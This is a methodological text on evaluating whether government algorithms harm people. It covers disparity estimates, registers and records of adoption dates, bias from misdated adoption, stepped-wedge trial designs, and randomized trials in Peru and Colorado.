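In their 2026 manuscript, Haim and Vaithianathan compare morning meetings, which had the score, with afternoon meetings, which did not. They do not use this design, because they include supervisors in the regression only as constants and do not use the lenient ones to find out what happened to the other children. Assignment to meetings was not random, because staff signed up for those that suited their schedules. After adoption, morning teams sent 48% of reports for investigation and afternoon teams 37%. Haim and Vaithianathan could not check whether this gap existed before adoption,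 because the timestamps were too unreliable to separate the earlier morning and afternoon meetings.

### Estimating a change in disparity

To find out whether a system widened a disparity, researchers estimate its effect on each group and subtract one effect from the other. The figures below are invented and show wrongful denials per 1,000 eligible applicants.

| | Adopting counties | Comparison counties | Effect |
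|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 → 90 | 60 → 70 | +20 |
| Group B | 40 → 55 | 40 → 50 | +5 |

The system added an estimated 20 wrongful denials in one group and 5 in the other, so it widened the gap by 15. This difference can be right even if the separate estimates are wrong. Suppose a factory closure in the adopting counties would have added 6 wrongful denials in each group even without the system. The true effects are then 14 and −1, but the system still widened the gap by 15. Parallel trends has to hold only for the gap between the groups, and it fails if the closure added more wrongful denials in group A than in the other group.

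The difference needs its own standard error. If the two effects have standard errors s_A and s_B and a correlation r, it is

√(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B).

If the estimates for two groups have standard errors of 4 and 3, the standard error of their difference is 5 if the estimates are uncorrelated and 3.6 if their correlation is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible because the same caseworkers and budget cuts affect both groups. A significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in the other do not establish that the effects differ, which is why the racial findings from the 121 counties with child protection scores were weak.

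Comparing denial or placement rates is not enough, since the groups may differ in how many people are eligible or in danger. Baron and colleagues therefore compare children with the same potential for later maltreatment:

Δ₁ = E[D | Black, Y\* = 1] − E[D | white, Y\* = 1],

where D is 1 if the agency places the child in foster care and Y\* is 1 if the child would face a new investigation at home. Δ₀ is the same difference among children with Y\* = 0, and the overall disparity averages the two according to how common each kind of child is. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential.

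Almost all of this disparity was among children in danger, where the agency placed 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children. Among children not in danger, the gap was small and insignificant. The agency may therefore have failed to protect white children, which needs a different remedy from needlessly removing Black children. A raw gap in placements doesn't show which of these problems an agency has.

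### Points, ratios and logarithms

Suppose a system raises the denial rate from 10% to 12% in one group and from 5% to 6% in another. The gap between the groups widens from 5 percentage points to 6, but the ratio stays at 2 because the rate rises by a fifth in both. Whether inequality grew depends on which measure is used, so a critic and the supplier could truthfully report different conclusions.

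If the second group's rate had risen to 6.5% instead, the gap would have widened to 5.5 points while the ratio fell to 1.85. The ratio also depends on whether one compares denials or approvals. In the original example, the ratio of denials stayed the same, but approvals fell from 90% to 88% in the first group and from 95% to 94% in the second, so the first group's approval rate fell from 94.7% to 93.6% of the second's.

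Percentage points are the better measure of how many people a system harmed. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the system caused 200 more denials in the first group and 100 more in the second. The ratio shows whether the system harmed one group proportionally more than existing practice did. A study should report all four rates and choose its main measure before seeing the results.

The choice also determines which parallel trends assumption a study makes, because trends that are parallel in points are seldom parallel in percentages or logarithms.

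Measuring gaps in percentage points can show a false effect when outside events change rates proportionally. Suppose denial rates for two groups start at 10% and 5% in adopting counties and at 8% and 4% in comparison counties, and a recession raises all four rates by a fifth. The gap widens by 1 point in the adopting counties and by 0.8 points in the others. Comparing these changes would suggest that the system widened the gap by 0.2 points, when the recession caused the entire increase.

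Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the parallel trends assumption holds on every scale. For county rates, it does essentially only if adoption was as good as random, if the distribution of rates would not have changed over time without the system, or if some counties fit the first description and the rest fit the second. Few rollouts meet any of these conditions. The scale doesn't matter for a single yes-or-no decision, because relabeling "denied" from 1 to 100 changes only the units, but it starts to matter when researchers turn decisions into rates and take logarithms.

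Roth and Sant'Anna also propose a test that adds the change in the comparison group's distribution of outcomes to the adopters' earlier distribution. If this gives any outcome a negative share, parallel trends cannot hold on every scale. In data on American minimum wages from 2007 to 2015, the test implied that a negative share of people would have earned about $5 to $7 an hour. The data from 2010 to 2015 passed the test, but that does not prove that the choice of scale doesn't matter.

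### Small groups, missing race and many tests

Harm to a small group is hard to detect. If a group makes up 2% of a county's 1,000 applicants, one more denial among its 20 members raises its denial rate by 5 percentage points. Even if the office wrongly denied none of them, the true rate of wrongful denials could be as high as 14%. Many counties will also have months with no denials in the group, and a regression that takes the logarithm of denials cannot use a zero. Pooling several years or counties helps, but combining small groups into one "other" category can hide the harm, because a rise in one group may cancel a fall in another.

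Race data are often missing, and not at random. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, race was unknown for 44% of the children. The hotline caller reports a child's race, and the agency confirms it with the family only after opening a case. A tool that reduces investigations could therefore reduce the number of children whose race is known, so figures by race from before and after adoption would cover different kinds of children.

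Recorded race can also be wrong. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, linked Michigan's child protection files to school records, which contain the race families report. Investigators had recorded a different race for about 9% of white children and 11% of Black children, mostly as multiracial or "other". Using the investigators' records hid about 24% of the disparity in foster care placement between Black and white children with the same potential for later maltreatment.

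This kind of error matters most if adoption changes it. For example, if a new system imports race from school records, the measured disparity could rise from 76% to 100% of its true size, an increase of nearly a third, without any change in how the agency treats children. Researchers can avoid this by taking race from the same outside source before and after adoption.

A study that tests four outcomes in each of five groups runs 20 tests. If the system has no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The method stops at the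 second, because 0.02 exceeds 0.0167, so only the first result remains significant.

The correction makes harm to small groups even harder to detect. Researchers can limit this problem by naming one or two main outcomes and the groups most at risk before they see the data, and by labeling everything else as exploratory. They should also publish the confidence interval for each group. An interval of −3 to +15 additional wrongful denials per 1,000 is not statistically significant, but a county should not take it as evidence that the group was unharmed.

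## Finding out who adopted what, and when

Comparing early and late adopters requires a list of places and starting dates, and few governments keep one. Eiermann had to build his own to study child protection scores. He and his research assistants searched state documents, newspaper archives and reports by advocacy groups, sent data requests to state governments, and checked their findings against several sources. The list covers all 50 states from 2013 to 2020 and gives each tool's start and end dates, whether it was a pilot, and the stage of a case at which staff used it. Officials in several places had considered a tool but never tried it, and someone searching only headlines could easily have counted those places as adopters.

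Besides the date, a study needs four other kinds of information, which usually come from different offices.

| What a study needs | Best source | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption date | The system's log of its first alert, score or decision | Contracts and registers give a different date |
| Version of the software | The supplier's release history | Updates arrive without a new contract |
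| Intensity of use | Logs, or invoices that count cameras or users | Suppliers and agencies treat them as confidential |
| Outcomes by place and period | Agencies' case records | National files hide small places |
| Group identity | Census or school records linked to case files | Agencies record race for only some people |

### Public registers

The Netherlands has one of the largest public registers of government algorithms. According to its *Dashboard* (2026), the Algorithm Register held 1,450 descriptions on June 5, 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. But about four in ten of the country's 342 municipalities had published none, including sizable cities such as Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht. The number of entries is also a poor guide to how much a city uses algorithms, since the small town of Asten had 13 and Eindhoven, one of the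 largest cities, had 6.

The register's coverage has improved. According to the Dutch data protection authority, more than half of the municipalities had registered nothing when the register held 1,000 entries (Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*). DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports that in 2024 the national audit office found 433 AI systems in 70 central government organizations, only 5% of them in the register. Not all of the systems had to be registered, and 167 were still experiments.

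The best way to test the register's coverage is to compare it with an agency's own list of algorithms. A 2025 letter to the Dutch parliament, published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, makes this possible for two agencies. Customs had identified 48 algorithms with a significant impact on people or companies and had published all of them. The benefits agency had identified 26 and published 5. A study that relied on the register would have missed most of the benefits agency's algorithms, which affect people on low incomes.

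The register has fields for the months in which an organization started and stopped using an algorithm, according to MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024). Organizations can leave both blank, because no law required them to register when the interior ministry issued this version of the standard. They also don't have to list algorithms they have withdrawn, so a system like Rotterdam's welfare fraud score, which the city suspended in 2021, could be missing. Leaving out withdrawn systems would bias a study toward those that worked well enough to keep. No field records the software's version.

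Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that government auditors checked 37 algorithm register entries from ten national organizations in 2026. The administrative fields were nearly always in order, so the start dates may be reliable. But two-thirds of the entries had no impact assessment, and an outsider could not follow a third of them. Five of the ten organizations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and some did not know whether the developer or the user should register them. This gap is probably worse in local government, which buys much of its software.

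The Algorithm Register's search results show when each entry was last changed, so a researcher has to open the entry to find the month when the software came into use. Mistaking entry dates for adoption dates would make the 416 descriptions that organizations added in eleven months look like a wave of adoption, although many probably describe software that is years old.

In the United Kingdom, central departments and their attached public bodies have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2025. By spring 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The duty does not cover local councils, so a missing record is no evidence that a council doesn't use AI. The government's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, gives the date each record was published, not the date the tool was adopted. The Open Rights Group, in *ORG and MPs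 call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), describes the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable.

Requiring disclosure doesn't guarantee useful information either. Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, but many of the statements are hard to find or contain little information, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that partly addresses this by saving dated copies of the statements and comparing their wording over time. An agency must have adopted a tool no later than the date of the first copy that mentions it. Researchers can do the same with archived copies of any city's website.

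### American inventories, surveys and contracts

American inventories mostly cover state agencies and leave out counties and cities. Connecticut's 2023 law requires a yearly inventory with each system's name and supplier, what it does, whether it helps make decisions, and whether the state assessed its impact beforehand. It does not require a starting date, so researchers can at best say that a system arrived between one year's inventory and the next. California's first inventory of high-risk systems listed none, even though the state's prison department was scoring inmates on their likelihood of reoffending at the time, as CalMatters pointed out in 2025.

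Such results depend heavily on definitions. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2018. According to Levy and colleagues, it spent its first months unable to agree on what counted as an automated decision system, including whether a spreadsheet did. Officials were also reluctant to tell the task force which systems the city used.

Police technology is somewhat better documented. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys a sample of police forces about their equipment every few years, but most small forces are not in every sample. Even repeated surveys of the same places can leave the date of adoption uncertain by many years. A Michigan force that had no plate readers in the state's 2015 survey but had them in the 2024 survey could have bought them in any year between. Students and volunteers compile the Atlas of Surveillance, a database run by the Electronic Frontier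 Foundation and the University of Nevada, Reno, from news stories and public documents about each force's technology. It is a good source for finding adopters but not non-adopters, because a town without a local newspaper may have no entry even if its police use the technology.

Researchers can estimate how many adopters such a list misses by compiling a second one independently. Suppose a news search finds 60 police forces with face recognition, records requests find 50, and 30 forces are on both lists. The news search found 30 of the 50 forces on the other list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all users, there are 60/0.6 = 100 users, and the search missed 40. The true number is probably higher, because a force that keeps its system quiet is likely to be missing from both lists.

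Contracts and invoices give the supplier, the price and often the number of cameras or user licenses. Grant records also help, because federal money paid for many local police surveillance programs after 2001, as Levy and colleagues note. But a police force may sign a contract months before it uses the system, use another agency's system without a contract, or start with a free trial. An update can also add AI to software that an office bought years ago.

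Freedom-of-information requests can fill some of these gaps, but they take time and many go unanswered. Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) describes requests to the ten largest Dutch municipalities for documents about their algorithms. Only Nijmegen replied within the legal limit of four weeks. Utrecht and Groningen also supplied documents, but late. So did Amsterdam, even though Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) calls it a frontrunner of the national register.

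Low response rates can bias a study. Offices that answer quickly probably keep better records, and they may also supervise their software better, so a study limited to them could underestimate the harm in other offices. Researchers will get more answers if they ask for a specific existing document, such as the invoice for the first month of service or the staff training schedule, than if they ask which algorithms an office uses.

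### What the EU AI Act will disclose

European Union law will require public bodies to disclose more about their use of AI. The AI Act classifies software that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with several uses in policing. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights (Article 27) and register the use in an EU database (Article 49). These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk rules for these uses to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already used into compliance, so many older systems may be missing from the database for years.

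A public body's entry will contain its name, a link to the supplier's entry, and summaries of the rights assessment and any data protection assessment, but it need not give the date use began. New systems must be registered before use, so the registration date will be the earliest possible adoption date. Together with the first mention of the system in a council document, it could narrow the adoption date to a few months.

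The full assessment will be more useful to researchers than the summary, because it has to state how long and how often the body intends to use the system and which groups it is likely to affect. But the body sends it to a national supervisory authority and does not have to publish it. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section of the database that the public can't see. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which would probably leave out a system like Indiana's. National registers will therefore still matter, but the Dutch one rests on government policy. Hermiq's *Dutch Algoritmeregister*, a software supplier's guide, describes the timetable for a legal duty as still evolving.

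### What a wrong date does to an estimate

Records that misstate who uses a system usually shrink the estimated effect, as hidden use of face recognition does. If half of the listed adopters have not started using the system yet, a true effect of 10 is estimated as 5. If a fifth of the comparison places are also using it unrecorded, the estimate falls to 3.

A wrong adoption date can also reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose the system adds 12 wrongful denials per 1,000 cases in its first year, while staff are learning, and 3 per 1,000 in each later year. If the register dates adoption one year late, the researcher treats the first year of use as the period before adoption. The estimate is then 3 − 12 = −9, and a harmful system appears to have prevented 9 wrongful denials per 1,000 cases.

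Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025), in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, worked out the bias for staggered rollouts in general. Even if the system has the same effect Δ in every place and period, the standard regression returns, for groups of equal size and fixed adoption records,

β = Δ × (Σ εᵢₜpᵢₜ) / (Σ εᵢₜDᵢₜ).

D is 1 if the records show that a group has the system, p is the share of the group actually using it, and ε is the expression that determined the regression's weights, D − D̄ᵢ − D̄ₜ + D̄. If the records are right, p equals D, and β equals Δ.

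In the three-period rollout used earlier, the early group is recorded as starting in period 2 and the late group in period 3. Over the three periods, ε is −1/6, 1/3 and −1/6 for the early group and 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6 for the late group, so the lower sum is 1/3. The table shows how errors in the records change the estimate when the true effect is 10.

| What really happened | Σ εp | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
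| The records are right | 1/3 | 10 |
| Half of the early group started only in period 3 | 1/6 | 5 |
| The whole late group started in period 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The early group stopped using the system in period 3 | 1/2 | 15 |

The last row shows that errors in the records can exaggerate harm as well as hide it. When the early group stops using its system, its wrongful denials fall by 10, just as the late group's rise by 10. The regression treats the early group's fall as the general trend, so its estimate of the effect on the late group is 20. Averaged with the correct estimate of 10 from the first comparison, this gives 15. Abandoned systems are easy to miss because a city may keep paying for software its staff no longer use.

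The newer estimators also depend on the recorded dates, so they don't solve this problem. Augustin and colleagues propose corrected versions that use only comparisons unaffected by the errors, which requires knowing roughly how far off the dates are. They also propose a two-step test. The researcher first checks whether not-yet-adopters and never-adopters followed parallel trends. If they did, the researcher checks whether recorded adopters had begun to diverge from not-yet-adopters before their official starting date. If so, the recorded adopters may have started early or changed their behavior in anticipation.

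They applied these methods to computer-based school exams in Indonesia, which the government introduced to reduce cheating. They estimate that about 15% of schools changed their behavior before officially switching in 2018, and up to 30% in 2019. But the test also suggested that trends had not been parallel for at least one cohort. Misdated adoption and diverging trends look alike in the data, and either could explain why police clearance rates rose three months before the first plate readers. The method for estimating the share of misdated places also assumes that records are equally unreliable everywhere in a given period. That is doubtful when big cities keep better records than small ones.

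A simpler safeguard is to treat the adoption date as a range. If a county signed its contract in March 2021 and logged its first decision in September, the researcher can leave out the months between and use February as the baseline. This loses half a year of data and excludes any harm during the start-up period, but it avoids misclassifying any month as before or after adoption. If the only records are the contract and a register entry from 2023, the range is two years, and it may be better to drop the county.

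### Outcome records that are restricted, masked or missing

Researchers can apply to the National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect for restricted files on child protection investigations. Eiermann published his code and the rest of his data, but anyone repeating his analysis has to apply for these files. They go back further than 2012 but are complete for every state only from that year. Eiermann needed several years of records from before adoption, so he had to drop three Florida counties that adopted a tool in 2013.

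Race was missing for 12.6% of the children in 2019. Eiermann found it for about a quarter of these in the same child's records from other years, and filled in the rest statistically to match each county's racial mix. This left about 9% of children with an estimated race. If such estimates are unrelated to what happened to the child, they shrink the measured racial gap by about 9%, so a gap of 10 percentage points appears as about 9. This error is small, but it would matter if the share of missing entries changed when a county adopted new software.

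Crime data have a larger gap. In January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting its old summary reports and took only detailed records of each incident. The Marshall Project reported in 2022 that nearly 40% of police agencies, including those of New York City and Los Angeles, submitted nothing for 2021. The FBI accepted summary reports again for 2022. The gap may be one reason why only 168 of the 216 agencies in the plate reader study, which covers 2017 to 2023, had data from both before and after their first camera.

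The new format also counts crimes differently. Under the old rules, if a burglar also stole the family's car, the police reported only the burglary. Now they report both. Suppose a force records 100 car thefts a month under the old rules and counts 4 more only as burglaries. When it changes format, recorded thefts rise by 4% without any additional crime. If it installs cameras in the same month, the cameras will look less effective than they are. If the comparison forces change format that month instead, the cameras will look more effective than they are. Researchers can limit the problem by using only forces that reported in the same format throughout, or by requesting the original incident records from each force.

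Benefit records are even harder to obtain, because the files that show whether a family was eligible also show its income and health. Agencies that run the systems may not collect useful data on outcomes. Gemeente.nu reports that when Dutch auditors examined algorithms at eight national organizations, only two had measurable indicators that matched the algorithm's purpose.

### A realistic route to access

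A research team can build a provisional list of adopters from public sources, then ask each place only to confirm or correct its date, which is much less work for a clerk than a general request. For data on outcomes, the most promising route is a secure data center. In the United States, the Census Bureau and other agencies run centers where approved researchers work on confidential files and take out only results that staff have checked for identifying details. Statistics Netherlands gives authorized institutions remote access to records on residents under similar controls. The Netherlands also has a national register with a field for starting dates, so it is a good candidate for this kind of study once its municipalities fill the gaps in the register. Approval to use confidential data often takes many months, and the data may arrive too late to influence a decision about renewing a contract.

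Suppliers hold the most accurate dates and logs, but many treat them as trade secrets. A government has the most power to change this before it signs. A contract could require the supplier to:

- record when each office or camera started and stopped, and which version it ran
- log every output along with what the official then did
- hand over these logs in a usable format each year and when the contract ends
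- let independent researchers use them, with no right to veto publication

A single town may not be able to insist on such terms. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) concludes that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the often weaker organizations that use their systems. States or groups of councils that buy together have more bargaining power. *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reports that the UK's privacy regulator is preparing guidance for councils on buying AI. This guidance could include model clauses.

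Keeping more data also creates risks. A full archive of plate readings shows where everyone drove, including people whom police never stopped, and an agency could later use it for something other than research. Researchers studying wrongful stops need only the alerts, the officers' responses and monthly totals, so police can delete the other readings. A harder objection to answer is that benefit claimants and families under investigation never agreed to take part. Bits of Freedom found that Dutch municipalities often apply their most invasive algorithms to such groups, and a research file would be one more collection of data about them. Secure access reduces the risk of leaks but does not give people a choice. These objections apply only to personal records. An agency can publish starting dates and version histories without identifying anyone.

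Researchers can also study small places without knowing their names. Eiermann lost most of his counties because the child protection file hides the names of small ones. The archive's staff could take a researcher's list of adoption dates, attach each date to the county's records, replace the county's name with a random number, and return the file. If only one county adopted in a given month, the date would identify it, so staff would have to round dates to the quarter or merge cohorts with nearby dates. The researcher would lose some precision about timing but regain most of the rural counties.

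## Designing a rollout that can be evaluated

Researchers who study a rollout afterward have to work out why some places went first and find out when each one started. A government that is still planning its rollout can avoid both problems by choosing the order at random and recording each start date as it happens. If it also pays reviewers to check a sample of decisions, it can learn within about a year whether the system harms people.

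### Drawing lots for the order

In a stepped-wedge trial, all places start without the system and are randomly assigned to groups, which switch to it on a fixed schedule until every place has it. In *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues (2026) recommend the design for changes that will go ahead whatever the trial finds, or that would be hard to reverse. Much government software fits both descriptions.

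Assigning adoption dates by lottery removes the selection problem because a county's reasons for wanting the system no longer affect when it adopts. Suppose 10 of 40 counties have just had a bad year and would recover without the system. If those ten volunteer to go first, their recovery will look like an effect of the system. If a lottery instead sorts the counties into four waves of ten, each wave gets an average of 2.5 recovering counties, so on average their recovery no longer makes early adopters look better. A single draw can still be uneven, but the standard error accounts for that. The state can reduce the risk by holding separate lotteries for large and small counties.

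Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, worked out what such a lottery guarantees. They treat each county's outcomes under every possible starting date as fixed, so the only randomness is in the date each county draws. If forty counties are split into four waves of ten, a fair lottery makes every possible split equally likely. Averaged over all these splits, the standard difference-in-differences regression gives a weighted average of the effects of adopting, provided counties do not change their behavior before they start. Researchers don't have to argue for parallel trends, because the lottery makes them hold on average. The usual clustered standard errors are, if anything, too large.

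Even with a lottery, counties may react before they adopt. A county that expects an AI assistant in nine months may stop replacing caseworkers who leave now. The standard regression can also still get the sign of a growing effect wrong, because some of the weights in its average can be negative.

Random adoption dates also let researchers test for an effect without assuming how counties vary. They suppose that the system had no effect anywhere, so each county would have recorded the same figures whatever its adoption date. They then repeat the lottery on a computer, perhaps 1,000 times, and recalculate the estimate each time. The p-value is the share of draws that give an estimate at least as large as the actual one.

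### A plan for 40 counties

Suppose a state wants to introduce an AI assistant that reads claim files and drafts recommendations for the county staff who decide benefit claims. It divides 15 months into five three-month periods and randomly assigns 40 counties to four waves of ten.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | – | assistant | assistant | assistant | assistant |
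| Wave 2 | – | – | assistant | assistant | assistant |
| Wave 3 | – | – | – | assistant | assistant |
| Wave 4 | – | – | – | – | assistant |

In each county and period, reviewers decide 200 randomly chosen cases again without knowing whether the county had the assistant. Before the rollout, 8% of these cases are wrongful denials, and the rate varies across counties with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

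In 2007 Hussey and Hughes published a formula for the variance of the estimated effect in such a trial, which Baio, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial*, give as

Var = Iσ²(σ² + Jσ_α²) / [(IU − W)σ² + (U² + IJU − JW − IV)σ_α²].

I is the number of counties and J the number of periods. U counts the county-periods with the assistant, here 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 100. For W, the planner squares the number of counties with the assistant in each period and adds up the squares, which gives 0 + 100 + 400 + 900 + 1,600 = 3,000. For V, the planner does the same with each county's number of periods with the assistant, which gives 10 × (16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 300. The variance from reviewing only 200 cases is σ² = 8 × 92/200 = 3.68 squared percentage points, and the variance between counties is σ_α² = 2² = 4. Then

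Var = 40 × 3.68 × (3.68 + 20) / (1,000 × 3.68 + 3,000 × 4) = 3,486/15,680 = 0.22.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.47 points. The trial would have an 80% chance of producing a result significant at the 5% level if the true effect were about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.3 points. It would therefore probably detect a rise in wrongful denials from 8% to 9.3%.

| Plan | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
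|---|---|---|
| 40 counties, 200 cases per county and period | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| 40 counties, 100 cases | 0.65 | 1.8 |
| 40 counties, 50 cases | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| 10 counties, 200 cases | 0.95 | 2.7 |

Ten counties, in waves of 3, 3, 2 and 2, would give a standard error twice as large. If the assistant raised wrongful denials from 8% to 10%, the trial would miss the increase more than 40% of the time. In those cases, an agency deciding 10,000 cases a year would wrongly deny 200 more people a year without knowing it. This estimate is a little optimistic, because the multiplier of 2.8 is too small for so few counties.

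The formula also treats each county's distance from the average as permanent. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues found that deaths in intensive care units were less closely correlated across periods than within one, so a unit's distance from the average does change over time. If each county's rate also moved by about 1 point from period to period, independently of the other counties, the 40-county plan would have a standard error of 0.53 and could detect an effect of 1.5 points.

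The main cost is the 40,000 reviews. Federal food-stamp reviews cost roughly $2,200 per case, and at that rate the total would be $88 million. If a senior caseworker could recheck a claim in two hours, the work would take 80,000 hours, or about one full-time reviewer per county for a year. These quicker reviews would miss mistakes that only a home visit or a call to an employer could reveal.

### When the effect grows with use

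The calculation so far holds only if the assistant has its full effect at once and the effect never changes. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, derived what the usual model estimates when the effect changes with time in use. In the 40-county plan, the model gives weights of 0.91, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.15 to the effects in a county's first, second, third and fourth periods of use. Suppose the assistant does no harm in the first period, then adds 1, 2 and 3 wrongful denials per 100 cases in the next three as staff stop checking its drafts. The true average is 1.5, but the model would on average estimate 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.46, or about −0.3. Even with proper randomization, the state would conclude that the assistant had slightly reduced wrongful denials.

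Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each period of use and then averaging them. This avoids the sign error but is less precise. In the 40-county plan, the standard error of the average rises from 0.47 to 0.68, and the smallest detectable effect from 1.3 to 1.9 points. The estimate for the fourth period of use, when any lasting harm would be clearest, has a standard error of 1.15, because only wave 1 reaches a fourth period and by then every other county has the assistant too.

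*Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs with Treatment Effects* (Hughes, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in planning a blood-pressure trial in 25 health facilities. The trial had an 82% chance of detecting the expected improvement six to twelve months after each facility started, but only a 39% chance of detecting an improvement of the same size during the later follow-up.

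The state can recover much of the precision by starting wave 4 after period 5 instead of during it. Ten counties then stay without the assistant throughout the study, and the number of reviews doesn't change.

| Standard error in points | Wave 4 starts in period 5 | Wave 4 starts after period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over four periods of use | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Fourth period of use alone | 1.15 | 0.98 |

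The later start lowers the smallest detectable average effect from 1.9 to 1.6 points. It also makes the fourth-period estimate more credible, because researchers can compare wave 1 directly with counties that have no assistant.

### What to settle before the draw

The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises departments to consult evaluation specialists and budget for the evaluation while they are still designing the system. The state should publish its analysis plan before it draws lots, because afterward it will be tempted to choose whichever measure looks best.

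In this plan, the main outcome would be the share of reviewed cases that are wrongful denials. Wrongful approvals and decision time would be secondary outcomes, since an assistant could reduce wrongful denials by approving more claims. The plan should also name the groups of claimants most at risk and set a sample size for each. If people with limited English make up a fifth of claimants, a random sample of 200 contains about 40 of them. With the same baseline rate, the smallest detectable effect for that group is 2.7 percentage points, no better than for all claimants in a ten-county trial. Reviewers can detect smaller effects in the group by sampling more of these claimants and weighting the results.

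A stopping rule sets in advance how much harm will halt the rollout. After wave 1 has used the assistant for one period, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.86 points. The state could commit to postponing wave 2 if the estimate exceeds 1.1 additional wrongful denials per 100 cases. A harmless assistant would trigger the rule about 10% of the time, and one that adds 2 wrongful denials per 100 cases would trigger it 85% of the time. Some false alarms are acceptable because a pause does little harm and can end after another period of data. The reviewers must finish before wave 2 starts, which may require a gap of several weeks between waves. If the state stops the trial permanently, the last estimate will tend to exaggerate the harm, because unusually high estimates trigger the rule.

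The state also has to control which version of the model staff use. If the supplier replaces the model in period 4, the effect changes on the same date in every county using it, rather than with how long each county has used it. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) shows that an analysis that assumes one of these patterns can give an estimate with the wrong sign when the other is true. The simplest remedy is a contract that freezes the version until the trial ends. If the supplier won't agree, the state should log every version and run the same 100 test claims through the assistant each month to detect unannounced changes.

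### Randomized trials in public agencies

Several public agencies have recently tested algorithmic tools by randomizing staff, cases or weeks of work within a single agency, rather than the order in which agencies adopted the tools.

Peru's environmental enforcement agency wanted to replace managers' judgment about which analyst should handle each case. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 analysts and 1,405 cases from August to December 2023. A lottery decided whether each analyst received a list of cases from an algorithm or from a manager. The algorithm first made lists for all the analysts. The agency then erased the lists for analysts in the manager group and let managers redistribute the same cases.

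About 40% of all cases finished on time, and analysts who had the algorithm's lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time. Managers had tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm had not. The agency also displayed suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases, which raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly where managers had assigned the cases. There was no detectable change in fines or appeals.

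The evidence for the 5-point loss is moderate. Repeating the lottery on a computer gave a p-value of 0.07. The agency also canceled some lists after the draw, 7 of 46 in the managers' group and 2 of 58 in the algorithm's group. If the canceled lists would have gone badly, the estimate of the managers' advantage is too large. Still, a before-and-after comparison would have mixed the algorithm's effect with that of the dozens of temporary analysts the agency hired in the same months.

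Colorado's test of an AI assistant on unemployment claims is closer to the 40-county plan. The assistant drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight state adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, with and without the assistant in alternating weeks. The starting condition for each adjudicator was chosen by lot. Six reviewers then compared their questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

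The assistant saved an average of 4 seconds per questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the state had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the work of the trial's unaided adjudicators to the same original questions, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have had more time than staff with a backlog. A comparison with past work would have credited the software with a gain that people achieved without it.

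Eight adjudicators are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The trial also used a small model that ran inside the state's own computer system to protect claimants' data, and a stronger model might do better. Old claims can't show whether better questions lead to fewer wrongful denials, because the claimants never received the new questions.

In the Colorado trial of child protection scores, a lottery decided which households' scores staff could see. A household kept its status if someone reported it again, so researchers could compare children over many months. They measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the child protection agency doesn't write. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills report that hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores staff could see than among the others.

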